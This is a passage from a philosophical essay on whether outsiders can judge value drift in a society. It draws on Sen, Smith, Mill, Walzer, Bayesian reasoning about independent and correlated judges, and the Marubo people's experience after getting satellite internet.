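Sen applies open impartiality to rich and poor countries alike. He suggests that a view from a distance may be useful in judging the stoning of adulterous women in Taliban Afghanistan, the selective abortion of female foetuses in China, Korea and parts of India, and capital punishment in the United States. Somebody dies in each of these practices, so they are closer to Smith's example of infanticide than to the decline of friendship.

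He had already conceded in the 1992 lecture that when everyone involved agrees to an arrangement, their agreement gives it an ethical force that outsiders' approval cannot match. A society that restored its old friendships because foreigners missed them might be following excellent advice, but its own members would not have chosen the result.

### Replies from readers of Rawls and Smith

Rawls's defenders deny that his theory is closed. In *Sen on Open and Closed Impartiality*, Elmore (2025) argues that Sen misjudges the original position by overlooking how it fits into the rest of Rawls's work. Elmore appeals to public reason, the practice of justifying basic political decisions by reasons that other citizens could accept. He also appeals to reflective equilibrium, the method of adjusting general principles and particular judgments until they fit together. On Elmore's reading, these leave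 plenty of room for open impartiality.

Elmore may well be right that reflective equilibrium has room for foreigners' objections, since people can consider them and revise their principles in response. But a society could also complete the process without consulting any foreigners, starting from judgments that had already drifted. Rawls was also looking for principles of justice, and he left people free to choose whom they spend time with. Neither side of this dispute says much about whether a society is worse off when its members stop inviting people who disagree with them.

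Other critics doubt that Smith's spectator can do what Sen wants. Golemboski (2018), in *The impartiality of Smith's spectator*, argues that people learn to imagine an impartial spectator from those around them, so the spectator shares the local morality and lacks only the self-interest. Golemboski imagines an owner in Virginia before the Civil War who punishes a slave for refusing to work. A Virginian of the time with nothing to gain either way would very likely have sided with the owner. Golemboski reads Smith's passage on infanticide in the same way. Plato and Aristotle could presumably have imagined a neutral observer, but they still did not condemn the practice.

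This is a good objection to relying on imagination, but it supports asking real people from elsewhere. Bréban and Gilardone (2020) distinguish imagined spectators from real ones in *A missing touch of Adam Smith in Amartya Sen's account*. Smith's impartial spectator, whom he sometimes calls "the man within", is a figure people imagine when they examine their own conduct. Sen's spectators are actual observers who take part in public discussion, closer to what Smith calls "the man without". Bréban and Gilardone accept that Sen is not entirely faithful to Smith but consider the two accounts compatible.

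They also think Smith can fill a gap in Sen's theory, which does not explain why people would change their minds after hearing a distant view. Their answer relies on Smith's idea of sympathy, the sharing of other people's feelings. Smith held that people enjoy finding that others feel as they do and dislike finding that they don't, so an observer's disapproval gives them a motive to reconsider. That motive would probably be weak in the friendship case, because people with plenty of agreeable company can do without a foreigner's sympathy.

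Golemboski's own remedy is for people to learn other moral traditions well enough to judge by them. Someone who grew up in the exposed society but has studied Confucian writing on friendship, or lived for some years in the neighbouring country, could do some of the judging that would otherwise need an outsider. This seems sensible, and cheaper than convening foreign panels, but it depends on people learning about other traditions from sources that AI curation has not already selected for them.

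Even when outsiders are right, their reasons may not persuade anyone. In *Are Reasons Enough?*, Mei objects that Sen expects people to turn their deepest convictions into reasons that everyone can assess. Following the French philosopher Paul Ricoeur, Mei argues that convictions belong to an inherited way of seeing the world and lose much of their meaning in translation. Mei gives the example of land, which economists treat as a factor of production but which may mean something quite different to the people who live on it. In the friendship case, the neighbours might say that one does not drop a friend over politics. If the exposed society then asks for data on stress and life satisfaction, the two sides are no longer discussing the same thing. Mei recommends that they learn about each other's history and traditions before looking for shared reasons. In *Distant voices*, Fraser (2012) also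 doubts that the spectator would be effective against something like infanticide, and concludes that Sen's approach leaves entrenched beliefs in "a limbo of fragile co-existence".

These objections concern whether a society would listen to outsiders. If it does not, their verdict can still be good evidence, but only third parties will benefit from it.

### Simmel's stranger

Smith knew too little about the North Americans, and the people who know a society best are usually those it has shaped. In a short essay of 1908, the German sociologist Georg Simmel described someone who avoids both problems. Simmel's "stranger" is a person who arrives and stays, as Jewish traders did in many European towns. The stranger deals with the local people every day but has no family ties or old loyalties among them. Simmel thought this made strangers more objective. By objectivity he meant a way of taking part,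 not detachment or indifference. Habit and piety did not bind strangers, so they were free to judge by more general standards.

Simmel's example was the Italian cities that brought in judges from elsewhere because every local candidate had ties to some family or faction. These judges had to be independent of the local feuds, but not of Italian culture, which they shared. Someone who judges value drift needs to be independent of the influences that may have caused it. A Swiss mediator might be neutral between the exposed society's political parties but still be unable to judge how its views of friendship have drifted, because the mediator has followed the same feeds for twenty years.

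Philo of Alexandria was the right kind of stranger to judge Greek infanticide. He was a first-century Jewish philosopher who lived in a largely Greek city, wrote in Greek and knew Plato's work thoroughly. He also belonged to a community that rejected the killing of infants, and he condemned it as murder. Philo had both the knowledge that Smith lacked about North America and the independence that Plato lacked about Greece. But his independence came from his community's law, and Greeks could have replied that he was only repeating it. Most people now agree with Philo because of what infanticide does to babies, not because he was a stranger.

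A newcomer to the exposed society in the friendship case would have both advantages only for a while. After a month, she would not know whether people had given up arguing or had only stopped arguing in restaurants. After ten years she would know, but by then she would have been using the same feeds and companions as everyone else.

### What an independent verdict is worth

Bayes' rule, the standard way to revise a probability given new evidence, makes the argument for outsiders exact. The new odds that a change was a loss are the earlier odds multiplied by a ratio, which is the chance of hearing a given verdict if the change was a loss divided by the chance of hearing the same verdict if it was not. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged. The figures below are invented, and each row starts from even odds.

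| Verdict | Chance of it if the change was a loss | Chance of it if it was not | Ratio | Probability of a loss afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The society approves | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 50% |
| One outsider says "loss" | 0.7 | 0.5 | 1.4 | 58% |
| Three independent outsiders all say "loss" | 0.343 | 0.125 | 2.744 | 73% |
| The same single outsider says "no loss" | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 38% |
| An outsider who condemns every unfamiliar change says "loss" | 1 | 1 | 1 | 50% |

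The first row is the earlier case of complete concealment, in which the society's approval carries no information. Warmer or more carefully considered approval would be no more informative, so long as it was as likely after a loss as without one.

The outsider in the second row is a mediocre judge, who calls a harmless change a loss half the time. Even so, when this outsider says "loss", the probability of a loss rises from 50 to 58 percent (1.4 / 2.4). If three such outsiders all say "loss" and their mistakes are unrelated, their ratios multiply (1.4 × 1.4 × 1.4 is about 2.74) and the probability rises to 73 percent. If only two of the three say "loss", it is about 54 percent, because the third opinion nearly cancels the other two. It would take nine outsiders, all agreeing, to pass 95 percent. For someone who started at 10 percent instead of 50, hearing all three say "loss" would raise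 the probability to 23 percent.

Outsiders who are inclined to disapprove of another society's new habits give stronger evidence when they judge that a habit involves no loss than when they judge that it does. An outsider who condemns every new habit provides no evidence about any of them, however independent the judgment. It therefore matters that many Amish churches have accepted e-bikes, because this shows that they don't condemn every new habit.

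The calculation depends only on the gap between 0.7 and 0.5, so the outsiders' distance helps only if it widens that gap. Distance often narrows it. If an outsider knows so little about the exposed society that the two chances are 0.55 and 0.5, the verdict moves even odds only to 52 percent. And if a woman in the exposed society has kept enough of her old standards to have chances of 0.7 and 0.5, her verdict is as informative as that of an outsider with the same chances. But it is hard to know that she has kept them, because people whose standards have changed may be just as sure that theirs have not.

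### Why a thousand insiders may count as two

The exposed society's one apparent advantage is that it contains far more witnesses, but their number counts for much less if they all tend to make the same mistakes. In that case, a thousand of its members might not outweigh three foreigners, even if each member is only slightly less reliable.

Suppose that each judge gives the change a score, and that each score contains some error. If the errors are unrelated, they partly cancel out, and the average of n scores has only 1/n of the variance of a single score. Now suppose that the errors of any two judges have a correlation of r. The variance of the average is then (1 + (n − 1)r)/n times that of a single score. This is the variance one would get from a smaller number of unrelated judges, namely

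n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

Survey statisticians use the same correction when they interview many people in the same village. With 1,000 judges and a correlation of 0.5, the formula gives an effective number of 1,000 / 500.5, or about two. Adding a million more judges would not help, because the effective number can never exceed 1/r, which here is two. Even a correlation of 0.01 reduces the effective number from 1,000 to 91.

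A poll of 1,000 people can measure very accurately what a society thinks and still be poor evidence about whether it is right. The respondents are redundant as judges to the extent that their errors are correlated, for instance because they read the same feeds and would be misled together. Agreement alone does not make them redundant, since each of them may have seen the facts correctly.

Shared error is also a separate problem from self-endorsement. The formula reduces a thousand insiders to about two judges, but even those two provide no information if every insider would have approved in either case. Judges who are individually informative may still be worth little as a group if they all got their information from the same newspaper.

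Outsiders can also share errors. The neighbours in the friendship case have the same schools and news, perhaps the same church, and very likely the same old grudge against the country next door. If their errors also have a correlation of 0.5, a thousand of them count as about two judges, just like the insiders. The three outsiders in the table would count as one and a half, and their agreement would raise a 50 percent probability to roughly 62 percent instead of 73. The 62 percent is approximate because the formula strictly applies to averages of scores, not yes-or-no verdicts.

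It is therefore better to ask people from several different places than many from one. If 1,000 outsiders come in equal numbers from five countries whose errors are unrelated to each other, each group of 200 counts as about two judges, and all five groups as about ten. The same applies within the exposed society, where some members differ more from the rest, so a few monks, teenagers and retired sailors may add more than another thousand office workers.

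### What the calculation takes for granted

Nobody knows the real values of these probabilities or correlations, but researchers could estimate some of them by describing past changes in unfamiliar societies to outsiders and asking which were losses. If a change counted as a loss when old people had fewer visitors afterwards, the researchers could check the answers against records. An outsider who did well would deserve more attention on that subject. The result might not apply to changes that leave no records, which are the ones people most want an outside opinion on. Outsiders who have never lived with the new habits may also misjudge what people gain from them, which would put their chance of a false alarm above 0.5.

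The calculation also requires everyone to mean the same thing by "loss". If one outsider is thinking of loyalty, another of health and a third of the will of God, they are answering different questions, and multiplying the ratios makes no sense.

Above all, there must be a fact about whether the change was a loss, since otherwise an outsider cannot have a 0.7 chance of detecting one. Relativists will dispute that there is such a fact. Choosing a standard, such as whether the sick have anyone to call on, partly solves this because outsiders can be right or wrong about whether it is met. But researchers can find that out by asking the sick, without consulting outsiders. Outside opinion would be most useful on whether the old friendships were worth having for their own sake, but it is much less clear that there is a fact about that.

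## The objection that outsiders have not lived the change

Critics of outside judgment can say that every less-exposed community easily sees what another society has lost, because it still has those things, but is likely to miss what that society has gained, because it has never experienced them. For example, a woman from a village who visits a cousin in the city may notice that people on the same staircase don't greet each other, as people in her village still do. She is less likely to notice the relief of living among people who don't know whom you had to dinner.

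In the friendship case, the neighbours see that people have stopped arguing with old friends. They cannot feel what it is like to stop dreading a brother-in-law's visits, or to have a patient companion at three in the morning. If outsiders see what was lost but not what was gained, they will tend to err in one direction, by calling harmless changes losses. Asking people from several less-exposed countries would not correct this error. Their mistakes about religion or politics may be unrelated, but they would share this one because none of them has lived the new life.

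### Mill's competent judges

John Stuart Mill gave this objection its best-known support in *Utilitarianism* (1861). He thought that some pleasures were better than others in quality, whatever their amount. To compare two pleasures, he proposed asking people who had experienced both. If all or almost all of them decidedly prefer one, regardless of any feeling that they ought to, it is the more desirable pleasure. If they disagree, the majority decides. Mill thought no one else could judge, just as only people who have felt two pains can say which is sharper. A fool may be more content than Socrates, but he can't compare their lives because he knows only his own.

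Applied strictly, this rule disqualifies most people in the friendship case. Only the exposed society's older members have lived both ways, since the neighbours know only the old friendships and the society's young people know only the new ease. If most of these older members are among the 85 percent who approve, the change seems to count as an improvement under Mill's majority rule.

However, Mill required more than experience. *Higher and Lower Pleasures* (Gibbs, 1986) describes Mill's judges as experienced and competent, and a person can be one without the other. Mill called the capacity for nobler feelings "a very tender plant", which can die from lack of use. He believed that people who exchange higher pleasures for lower ones have usually already lost the ability to enjoy the higher ones. A man who has avoided disagreement for twenty years may remember arguing with his friends but no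 longer be able to enjoy it, in which case his preference for easy company would not count.

This second condition protects Mill's test from self-endorsement, but it also makes the test easy to abuse. A defender of the old friendships could dismiss everyone who prefers the new life as having lost the capacity for the old one. The exposed society could likewise say that visitors who dislike its way of life have never developed the capacity for it. A fair test would need evidence of capacity that did not depend on people's preferences, and Mill did not propose a way to get it. One way would be to have people spend six months among argumentative friends before asking them which life they preferred.

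Mill's rule is also too narrow for the objection, because he applied it only to the question of which way of life is more agreeable, "apart from its moral attributes and from its consequences". Perhaps the old friendships mattered because they stopped political opponents from hating each other, or because friends owe each other loyalty. Mill's judges have no special authority on those questions, and an outsider who has never used an AI companion could investigate hatred between opponents as well as anyone.

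### Experiences that nobody can value in advance

The philosopher L. A. Paul argues in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that some experiences teach people things they could not have learned any other way. Tasting a durian for the first time is a small example. Some also change what people care about, as having a child often does. The standard method of rational choice is to assign a value to each possible outcome, weight it by its probability and choose the option with the highest total. Paul argues that this method fails when people cannot imagine an outcome well enough to value it, and when their values afterwards will differ from the ones they are using to decide.

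Paul's most famous example is an offer to become a vampire. Your friends have all accepted. They love it, and they tell you that no human can understand what it is like. They are sincere, but the change itself may have made them love it. Humans cannot know what the vampires have gained, and the vampires' approval is poor evidence that they gained anything by human standards. The neighbours are placed much like the humans, and the exposed society much like the vampires.

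But Paul is concerned with people choosing their own futures, and judging a society differs from that in two ways. First, Paul doubts that someone deciding whether to have a child should rely on statistics about other parents, because they do not show how this particular person would respond. Someone judging a whole society wants to know how most people responded, so averages are much more useful. Second, value drift happens gradually. Muting one acquaintance is a much smaller change than becoming a vampire, and most of the neighbours have probably avoided a tiresome friend for a month and liked the break. They can imagine the first steps of the change quite well, but the later ones less and less.

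### Understanding a practice by its own rules

An outsider can also misunderstand what people are doing. The British philosopher Peter Winch argued in *The Idea of a Social Science* (1958) that an action has its meaning within a practice, and that an observer has to understand the practice by its own rules. His best-known example, from a 1964 article, is the Azande of Central Africa, whom the anthropologist E. E. Evans-Pritchard had studied. The Azande believed that witchcraft was an inherited substance in the body that a post-mortem could reveal. Evans-Pritchard noticed that a few such discoveries ought to prove whole clans to be witches, but the Azande did not draw that conclusion. Winch replied that they had no interest in building a theory of witchcraft, and that a European who pressed them towards the contradiction had mistaken the practice for a kind of science.

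The neighbours in the friendship case may make a similar mistake when they say that people in the exposed society "drop" their friends. If friendship there now means enjoying someone's company while it lasts, no longer meeting is no more a betrayal than leaving a café. But even when the neighbours understand that friendship there no longer includes a duty of loyalty, they may still regret the loss of that duty. Winch himself thought people could come to understand a foreign practice by extending their own ways of thinking, helped by the fact that every society has to make sense of birth, sex and death.

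In *Understanding and Ethnocentricity* (1985), the Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor argued that observers should not force other people's lives into their own categories, but that this does not oblige them to accept everything those people believe about themselves. He proposed a "language of perspicuous contrast", which describes two ways of life as different responses to something both must deal with. Earlier writers had treated magic either as failed technology or as pure symbolism. Taylor suggested that it might combine controlling nature with being in harmony with it, two aims that modern Europeans keep apart. Under this description, the European separation of these aims is also only one possibility and is open to criticism.

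A similar contrast is possible for friendship. People in both countries have friends who are sometimes wrong about something important. In one country they keep the friend and put up with the quarrels, while in the other they avoid the quarrels and end the friendship when that takes too much effort. Both sides could probably accept this description, and both could see the drawbacks of their own arrangement.

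Taylor's approach answers much of the objection, because it requires outsiders to understand a gain without having felt it. Such understanding comes in degrees, as the British philosopher Mary Midgley argued. Insiders could test it by asking neighbours to write an account of the new life and its attractions, then seeing whether they can tell it from accounts by their own members. A neighbour who failed would not yet be in a position to judge, and one who passed could still have trouble ranking the two ways of life, since describing both fairly does not show which is better.

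### Walzer's connected critic

The American political theorist Michael Walzer doubts that the best critics come from outside, however much they understand. In *Interpretation and Social Criticism*, Walzer (1985) disputes the common belief that criticism requires detachment. He thinks good critics need neither emotional detachment, which is freedom from the warmth and loyalties of membership, nor intellectual detachment, which is freedom from their society's usually flattering view of itself.

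Walzer suspects that people think critics must be detached because they confuse detachment with marginality. Many critics have lived on the edge of their societies, like Simmel's stranger, but that did not make them dispassionate. They had an awkward, often resentful connection to the people they criticised, and without it they might have had no reason to criticise anybody. Walzer's model is the "connected critic", a member who argues with other members by appealing to principles they share. He gives Gandhi in India and Orwell in Britain as examples. Such critics need some distance from the powerful, but Walzer thinks a very small distance is enough.

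Walzer illustrates the difference with two biblical prophets. Amos accused rich Israelites of lying down beside their altars on clothes they had taken as pledges for debts. His listeners knew the law in Exodus that a lender must return a poor man's cloak by sunset because the man has nothing else to sleep in, so they could see that they were breaking a rule they claimed to honour. Jonah was sent to the foreign city of Nineveh, where he announced in a single sentence that the city would be destroyed in forty days. He knew nothing of its customs or its gods. Walzer thinks that an outsider like Jonah can appeal only to a minimal code that nearly every society recognises, which forbids such things as massacre and extreme cruelty.

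The minimal code does not cover the decline of friendship. Criticising that decline requires a discussion of what friendship means to the people concerned, and Walzer would leave that discussion to them. He also thinks outside critics are dangerous when they are determined to succeed. Lenin and his friends returned from the West with a theory that had no roots in Russian values, and once in power they had to force it on people.

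These are good reasons to prefer an inside critic when there is one, but they mostly concern persuasion and politics. Jonah's ignorance did not make him wrong about Nineveh. The Ninevites also repented, as Walzer concedes in passing, and none of Israel's own prophets had that success.

### When the shared values have drifted

Amos could accuse the merchants of hypocrisy because their conduct had changed but their professed ideals had not. A connected critic in the exposed society may have no hypocrisy to expose, because people's ideals of friendship have changed along with their conduct. If she says, "We have abandoned our friends," most people will answer that they don't see it that way.

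Walzer's discussion of false consciousness, the Marxist idea that workers can misunderstand their own interests, seems to make this worse. He allows that workers can be wrong about facts, such as how unequal incomes are, but asks how they could be wrong about the value of equality in their own lives. By the same reasoning, the 85 percent could be wrong about how many people fall ill with nobody to call on, but they could hardly be wrong about what an argumentative friend is worth to them.

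The best reply on Walzer's behalf is that a society's older texts and ideals remain available after most people have stopped living by them. If the exposed society resembles a European one, its members still have the book of Proverbs, with its line "faithful are the wounds of a friend". They also have novels about friendships that survive a war, and they probably still praise loyalty at funerals. Following the Italian Marxist Antonio Gramsci, Walzer argues that critics often take something secondary in a tradition and make it central. John Locke defended the then revolutionary idea of religious toleration by appealing to the old Protestant belief that only sincere faith can save anyone. Walzer suggests that looking back may even be best in a passive and decadent society, though he adds that people will then argue about what counts as decadence.

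This reply shows that an inside critic can still have something to say after values drift, but it does not guarantee that anyone will find the old ideals compelling. Plenty of people enjoy novels in which gentlemen fight duels over an insult, and almost none conclude that they should be more willing to fight. Most would call the decline of duelling an improvement, so an ideal's survival in literature is not evidence that a society was wrong to abandon it. AI systems may also choose which old texts people come across and summarise them to suit current tastes.

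The neighbours could support the inside critic's argument as witnesses. A reader who finds the proverb quaint might take it more seriously after a weekend with two old friends who still criticise each other frankly and meet every Thursday. Their friendship would be evidence that the proverb describes something people enjoy. Walzer notes that critics who have travelled can bring ideas home, provided they connect them to the local culture.

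### Acquaintance at the cost of independence

Outsiders could answer the charge that they have not lived the change by going to live it. But they would then be like the newcomer who ends up using the same feeds as everyone else, because the exposure they need to know the change firsthand also makes their judgment less independent.

The damage is uneven, though. Suppose a newcomer has lived in the exposed society for ten years and knows it well. If she has kept her old standards, her chance of calling the change a loss is 0.8 when it was one and 0.3 when it was not. Suppose also that there is an 80 percent chance that those years have converted her, in which case she will approve of the change either way. The figures are invented, and each row starts from even odds that the change was a loss.

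| Her verdict | Risk of conversion | Chance of it if the change was a loss | Chance of it if it was not | Probability of a loss afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Loss" | None | 0.8 | 0.3 | 73% |
| "Loss" | 80% | 0.16 | 0.06 | 73% |
| "No loss" | None | 0.2 | 0.7 | 22% |
| "No loss" | 80% | 0.84 | 0.94 | 47% |

An outsider who comes to live in the new culture may be converted to its values, so her approval is nearly worthless as evidence. That risk does not weaken her judgment that something has been lost, because a converted newcomer would not have made it. People who have lived with the new culture for years and still object to it therefore deserve particular attention.

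This result assumes that exposure pushes people only towards approval, and that it is equally likely to convert them whether or not the change was a loss. Homesickness pushes people towards disapproval. If one newcomer in ten says "loss" from homesickness, whatever the truth, then the probability that the change was a loss, given that a newcomer says so, falls from 73 to about 61 percent. It falls this much because few other newcomers object, so a small number of homesick ones make up a large share of those who do.

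One could also ask the newcomer for her opinion after a month, a year and five years. If she changed her mind just after discovering that people now do their arguing in clubs, she probably learned something. If she changed it without discovering any new fact, conversion is the more likely explanation. But she also came to learn how the new life feels, and she could learn that without being able to point to a new fact. She herself might be unable to tell whether she had discovered the charm of easy company or lost her taste for argumentative company.

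### Migrants and returnees

Migrants from the neighbouring country to the exposed society have lived both ways of life, so they can say which habits they had to give up and what they got in return. But they chose where to go, so they cannot speak for everyone they left behind. Walzer observes that political refugees pick their refuge by standards they already hold, as Locke did when he chose Protestant Holland. A migrant to the exposed society may have moved because she was tired of arguing with her family.

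Returnees have a different advantage. A man who left the exposed society before the drift and comes back twenty years later has not adjusted to it gradually, so he notices the change immediately. He can report how he and his friends used to behave, and that they enjoyed it. But he missed the years in which people found the new life attractive, and would have to stay for some time to learn why. Like the society's older members, he may blame the country for changes that came with age.

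Someone who has lived through a change can still misjudge it, as the German philosopher Max Horkheimer did. He spent the 1940s in exile in America and then returned to Germany. Walzer, in *Social Criticism and Social Theory*, discusses an essay from the mid-1960s in which Horkheimer compared pedestrians past and present. Around 1900, a person looked both ways and crossed the street as he chose, whereas now a crowd watched the traffic light and waited for orders. Horkheimer took this as a sign that individual freedom was declining. Walzer replies that people waiting at a light are often deep in conversation, perhaps about politics, and that Horkheimer never tried to find out whether people who obeyed traffic signals were conformists in anything else. Horkheimer had lived in both periods, although he was only about five in 1900, but his experience did not help him much because he had already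 decided what he would find.

### The Marubo after satellite internet

The Marubo, an Indigenous people of about 2,000 in the Brazilian Amazon, seem at first to be a whole community that has known life before and after the change. Their villages along the Ituí River got high-speed internet in September 2023 through Starlink, SpaceX's satellite service. Jack Nicas of The New York Times visited them and published a report in June 2024, which the NZ Herald reprinted.

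The most useful witness in the report is Tsainama Marubo, who was 73. She told Nicas that everyone had been happy at first, and the report lists video calls with distant relatives and help in emergencies among the benefits. She said things had since got worse, because young people had become lazy and were less interested in making dyes and jewellery. But she added, "But please don't take our internet away." Her views are consistent, since she thought that one effect was a loss and still wanted the service. A yes-or-no survey would not have recorded both views.

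Tsainama could compare village life before and after Starlink, and in nine months her own values had had little time to change. But she could not say what the internet was like for a teenager. Two 15-year-old girls told Nicas that they chatted with strangers on Instagram. One now dreamed of travelling the world, and the other wanted to be a dentist in São Paulo. An elder may see these ambitions as the start of their leaving, though the girls presumably see them as a gain. The girls had much less experience than Tsainama of the life they might give up.

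The leaders also noticed a problem quickly. Enoque Marubo, who had helped bring in the antennas, admitted that the internet had disrupted the daily routine, and that people in the village who do not hunt, fish and plant do not eat. The leaders limited access to two hours in the morning, five in the evening and all day on Sunday. Their response counts against the idea that such changes always go unnoticed by the people undergoing them, though missed meals are much easier to notice than a change in what people admire.

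Enoque and his father, Sebastião, are returnees. Sebastião was one of the first Marubo to live outside the forest, in the 1960s, and came back with a boat motor that cut journeys from weeks to days. Enoque has divided his life between forest and city and once worked as a graphic designer for Coca-Cola. By Mill's rule they should be among the best judges available, but Enoque sounded more hopeful than his father. Sebastião recalled a shaman's vision of a handheld device that would be good for the people at first but would end in war. Enoque expected much more benefit than harm, "at least for now", and pointed out that calls for help after snakebites had already saved lives. Alfredo Marubo, the internet's strongest critic in the tribe, feared that the Marubo would lose a history they pass on by word of mouth. He and Enoque led competing associations and were rivals before the antennas arrived,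 so it is hard to tell how much their rivalry influenced their views of the internet.

Tsainama's "before" was also already partly exposed to outside influence, since Starlink turned occasional internet access into daily access. 404 Media's *‘Remote’ Amazonian Tribes Have Been Using the Internet for a Long Time* draws on the anthropologist Javier Ruedas, who visited the villages several times between 1997 and 2009. Many Marubo families also keep a home in the town of Atalaia do Norte, where children go to school and people go online. They liked Orkut, a social network that closed in 2014, and then moved to Facebook. Ruedas recalls that elders were already worried in 2009 about outside influences on family life.

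People elsewhere soon passed judgment on the Marubo without having met any. The celebrity news site TMZ ran a headline saying that Starlink had left a remote tribe addicted to pornography. Nicas had written that minors were watching pornography, and had reported Alfredo's statements that young men were sharing explicit videos in group chats and that some leaders had noticed more aggressive sexual behaviour, but he had not called anyone addicted. The advocacy site Human Progress drew almost the opposite lesson from the same report, quoting Tsainama's plea as a sign that the Marubo understood that too much screen time was better than boredom and isolation. Both outlets could have reached their conclusions about the internet without any report on the Marubo.

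Both rivals objected to the headlines. According to Xataka On's *An Amazon Tribe That Recently Gained Access to the Internet*, Enoque called the claims "unfounded, false" and disrespectful of the tribe's autonomy. Alfredo said the headlines could do irreversible damage and criticised the Times for focusing on the internet's negative effects. His earlier complaint about the internet had been part of an argument among people who knew him and his other views. This supports Walzer's view that criticism depends on its setting, because strangers turned the same complaint into contempt for the whole tribe.

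In May 2025 the tribe, Enoque and the Brazilian activist Flora Dutra sued the Times, TMZ and Yahoo for at least $180 million each. Enoque represented the tribe in the suit, according to the caption of a court filing by TMZ (2025), so the suit may not reflect the views of Alfredo's side. A California judge dismissed the case against the Times and TMZ that September, according to the Associated Press report *Judge Dismisses Indigenous Amazon Tribe’s Lawsuit Against The New York Times* (2025). The judge found that the Times had not described the tribe as addicted, and declined to decide whether the coverage was disrespectful.

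The lawsuit also raised the question of how long an outsider has to stay. Nicas wrote that he spent a week with the Marubo, while the plaintiffs claimed he spent less than 48 hours in the village. In either case he could see teenagers on their phones during a meeting and write down what people told him, but he could not learn from watching the teenagers that their elders had voiced similar worries fifteen years earlier. Ruedas knew this because he had kept going back and stayed in touch with Marubo people online.

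The Marubo face outside influences besides the internet. In September 2026 Brazilian federal prosecutors opened an inquiry into reports that foreigners, tourists and outside funders were entering the territory without permission, and into "abusive" proselytising there. Santos (2026), in *Entradas sem autorização no Vale do Javari expõem Marubo a riscos sanitários*, reports that the inquiry centres on a Marubo village on the upper Ituí. If young people there lose interest in the shamans' teaching, an elder can report the change but may not know whether phones or missionaries caused it.

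## Relativist objections to judging another society

A newcomer who has lived in the exposed society for ten years may call the decline of the old friendships a loss. A relativist can accept that she knows the society well and still object that she is judging other people's friendships by her own country's standard, which has no authority over them.

This objection rests on an observation at least as old as the Greek historian Herodotus, who wrote in the fifth century BC. In his story, King Darius of Persia asked some Greeks how much money it would take for them to eat their dead fathers, and they said no amount would persuade them. Darius then asked the Callatiae, an Indian people who did eat their dead parents, how much it would take for them to burn the bodies instead, and they cried out in horror. In *Styles of Moral Relativism* (2013), the British philosopher Miranda Fricker retells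 the story and warns that different customs do not by themselves show deeply different moralities. Both peoples cared a great deal about treating a dead father properly, which may be why each found the other's funerals so shocking.

### A method, a claim about truth and a demand for tolerance

Relativism can be a rule of method for fieldwork that only postpones judgment. An anthropologist who watches parents arrange their daughter's marriage should set her own feelings aside until she has found out what a marriage is for in that village, who may refuse one, and what happens to those who do. Winch's warning about the Azande was advice of this kind.

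Relativism can also be a claim about moral truth, as in the relativist's reply to the neighbours. On this view, "it is wrong to drop a friend over politics" might be true by the neighbours' standards and false by those of the exposed society, with no further fact about who is right. The American philosopher David Velleman defends such a view in *Foundations for Moral Relativism*. He says the case for it consists of two observations rather than an argument: people have lived by incompatible moral norms, and nobody has ever shown that one set is valid for everyone.

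Many people who call themselves relativists mainly want tolerance. They think that nobody should condemn another society's values or interfere with them.

A person can hold any one of these views without the others. A missionary may spend years learning what polygamy means to the people who practise it and then preach against it. Mill thought polygamy wrong wherever it occurred but opposed forcing the Mormons to give it up. A relativist about moral truth who comes from a nation of conquerors could consistently say that conquest is right by her nation's standards. So the success of the method in anthropology is not evidence for the claim about truth, and neither implies tolerance without a further premise.

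### The anthropologists' statements of 1947 and 1999

The best-known official defence of relativism, the American Anthropological Association's *Statement on Human Rights* (1947), combines all of these views. The anthropologist Melville Herskovits wrote it in response to the United Nations Commission on Human Rights, which was drafting the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. The association now says he wrote it in a personal capacity, but its journal printed it as a submission from the executive board, and it came to represent the profession's position.

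Herskovits asked how a declaration could apply to all human beings without merely listing the values of Western Europe and America. He wrote that a group's customs shape its members' hopes and morals from birth, so subtly that only considerable training makes them aware of it. Everyone grows up convinced that their own way of life is the best. Most peoples, he argued, did little harm with this conviction because they tolerated other ways of life. But Europeans and Americans had expanding economies, control of weapons and an evangelical religion, and they treated other people's differences as a reason to act. They spoke of the "white man's burden" while they exploited millions of people, denied them control of their own affairs, and in some places exterminated them.

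From this history Herskovits drew three principles. First, individuals develop their personalities through their culture, so respect for individuals requires respect for cultural differences. Second, science supports that respect, because nobody has discovered a technique for ranking cultures by quality. Third, standards and values are relative to the culture they come from, so to the extent that a declaration grew out of one culture's moral code, it would not apply to mankind as a whole.

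The second principle is the weakest. If nobody can rank cultures, nobody can show that a culture that respects others is better than one that conquers them. Herskovits plainly thought it was better, since he called the consequences of European arrogance disastrous for mankind. He based his case for tolerance on the harm colonialism had done, and the lack of a technique for ranking cultures did not strengthen it.

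He also made an exception for political systems that denied citizens a part in their government or set out to conquer weaker peoples. He hoped that the people's own underlying values could be used to restrain such systems. This is close to Walzer's connected criticism, since the critic appeals to what the society already believes. The following year, the anthropologist Julian Steward objected that the exception, which might have been meant for Germany, undermined the whole defence of tolerance. He argued that anthropologists must either tolerate everything or oppose intolerance and conquest in all their forms.

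Herskovits wrote in the statement that a people may regard something as a right in one period and as antisocial in another, and that a later age would lock up the saint of an earlier one. This bears directly on value drift, since on this view the exposed society's own past is foreign to it in much the same way as the neighbouring country is.

In June 1999 the association's members adopted a very different text, the *Declaration on Anthropology and Human Rights* (1999). They accepted an ethical responsibility to "protest and oppose" whenever any society denies its own members or others the chance to realise their capacity for culture. They started from the Universal Declaration, the project Herskovits had criticised, and added collective rights and a right to a clean environment. But they kept some of his suspicion, contrasting their respect for concrete human differences with the "abstract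 legal uniformity of Western tradition".

The association explained the change in its *2020 Statement on Anthropology and Human Rights*. After the Cold War, human rights became much more important in international politics, and anthropologists had begun to combine research with activism, especially for vulnerable Indigenous peoples. The aim of protecting weak peoples had not changed much. In 1947 relativism seemed to offer them better protection against colonial governments, while by 1999 Indigenous peoples were using human rights against states and companies. The vote could not settle whether moral truth is relative.

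Under the 1999 declaration, the neighbours in the friendship case would have little to protest about. It recognises a right of people and groups to "produce, reproduce and change" their forms of life, as long as they do not diminish the same capacity in others. The exposed society has changed its form of friendship, and nobody has obviously lost any rights. One could ask whether drift counts as exercising this right, but one could ask the same of most cultural change.

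### When the weaker society does the judging

Herskovits was worried about judges who have power over the people they judge. He wrote that no individual can develop fully when "men who have the power to enforce their commands" call that person's way of life inferior. The neighbours in the friendship case have no such power, and neither do the Amish over other Americans or the Marubo over São Paulo. If they call a change in the stronger society a loss, its members can ignore them.

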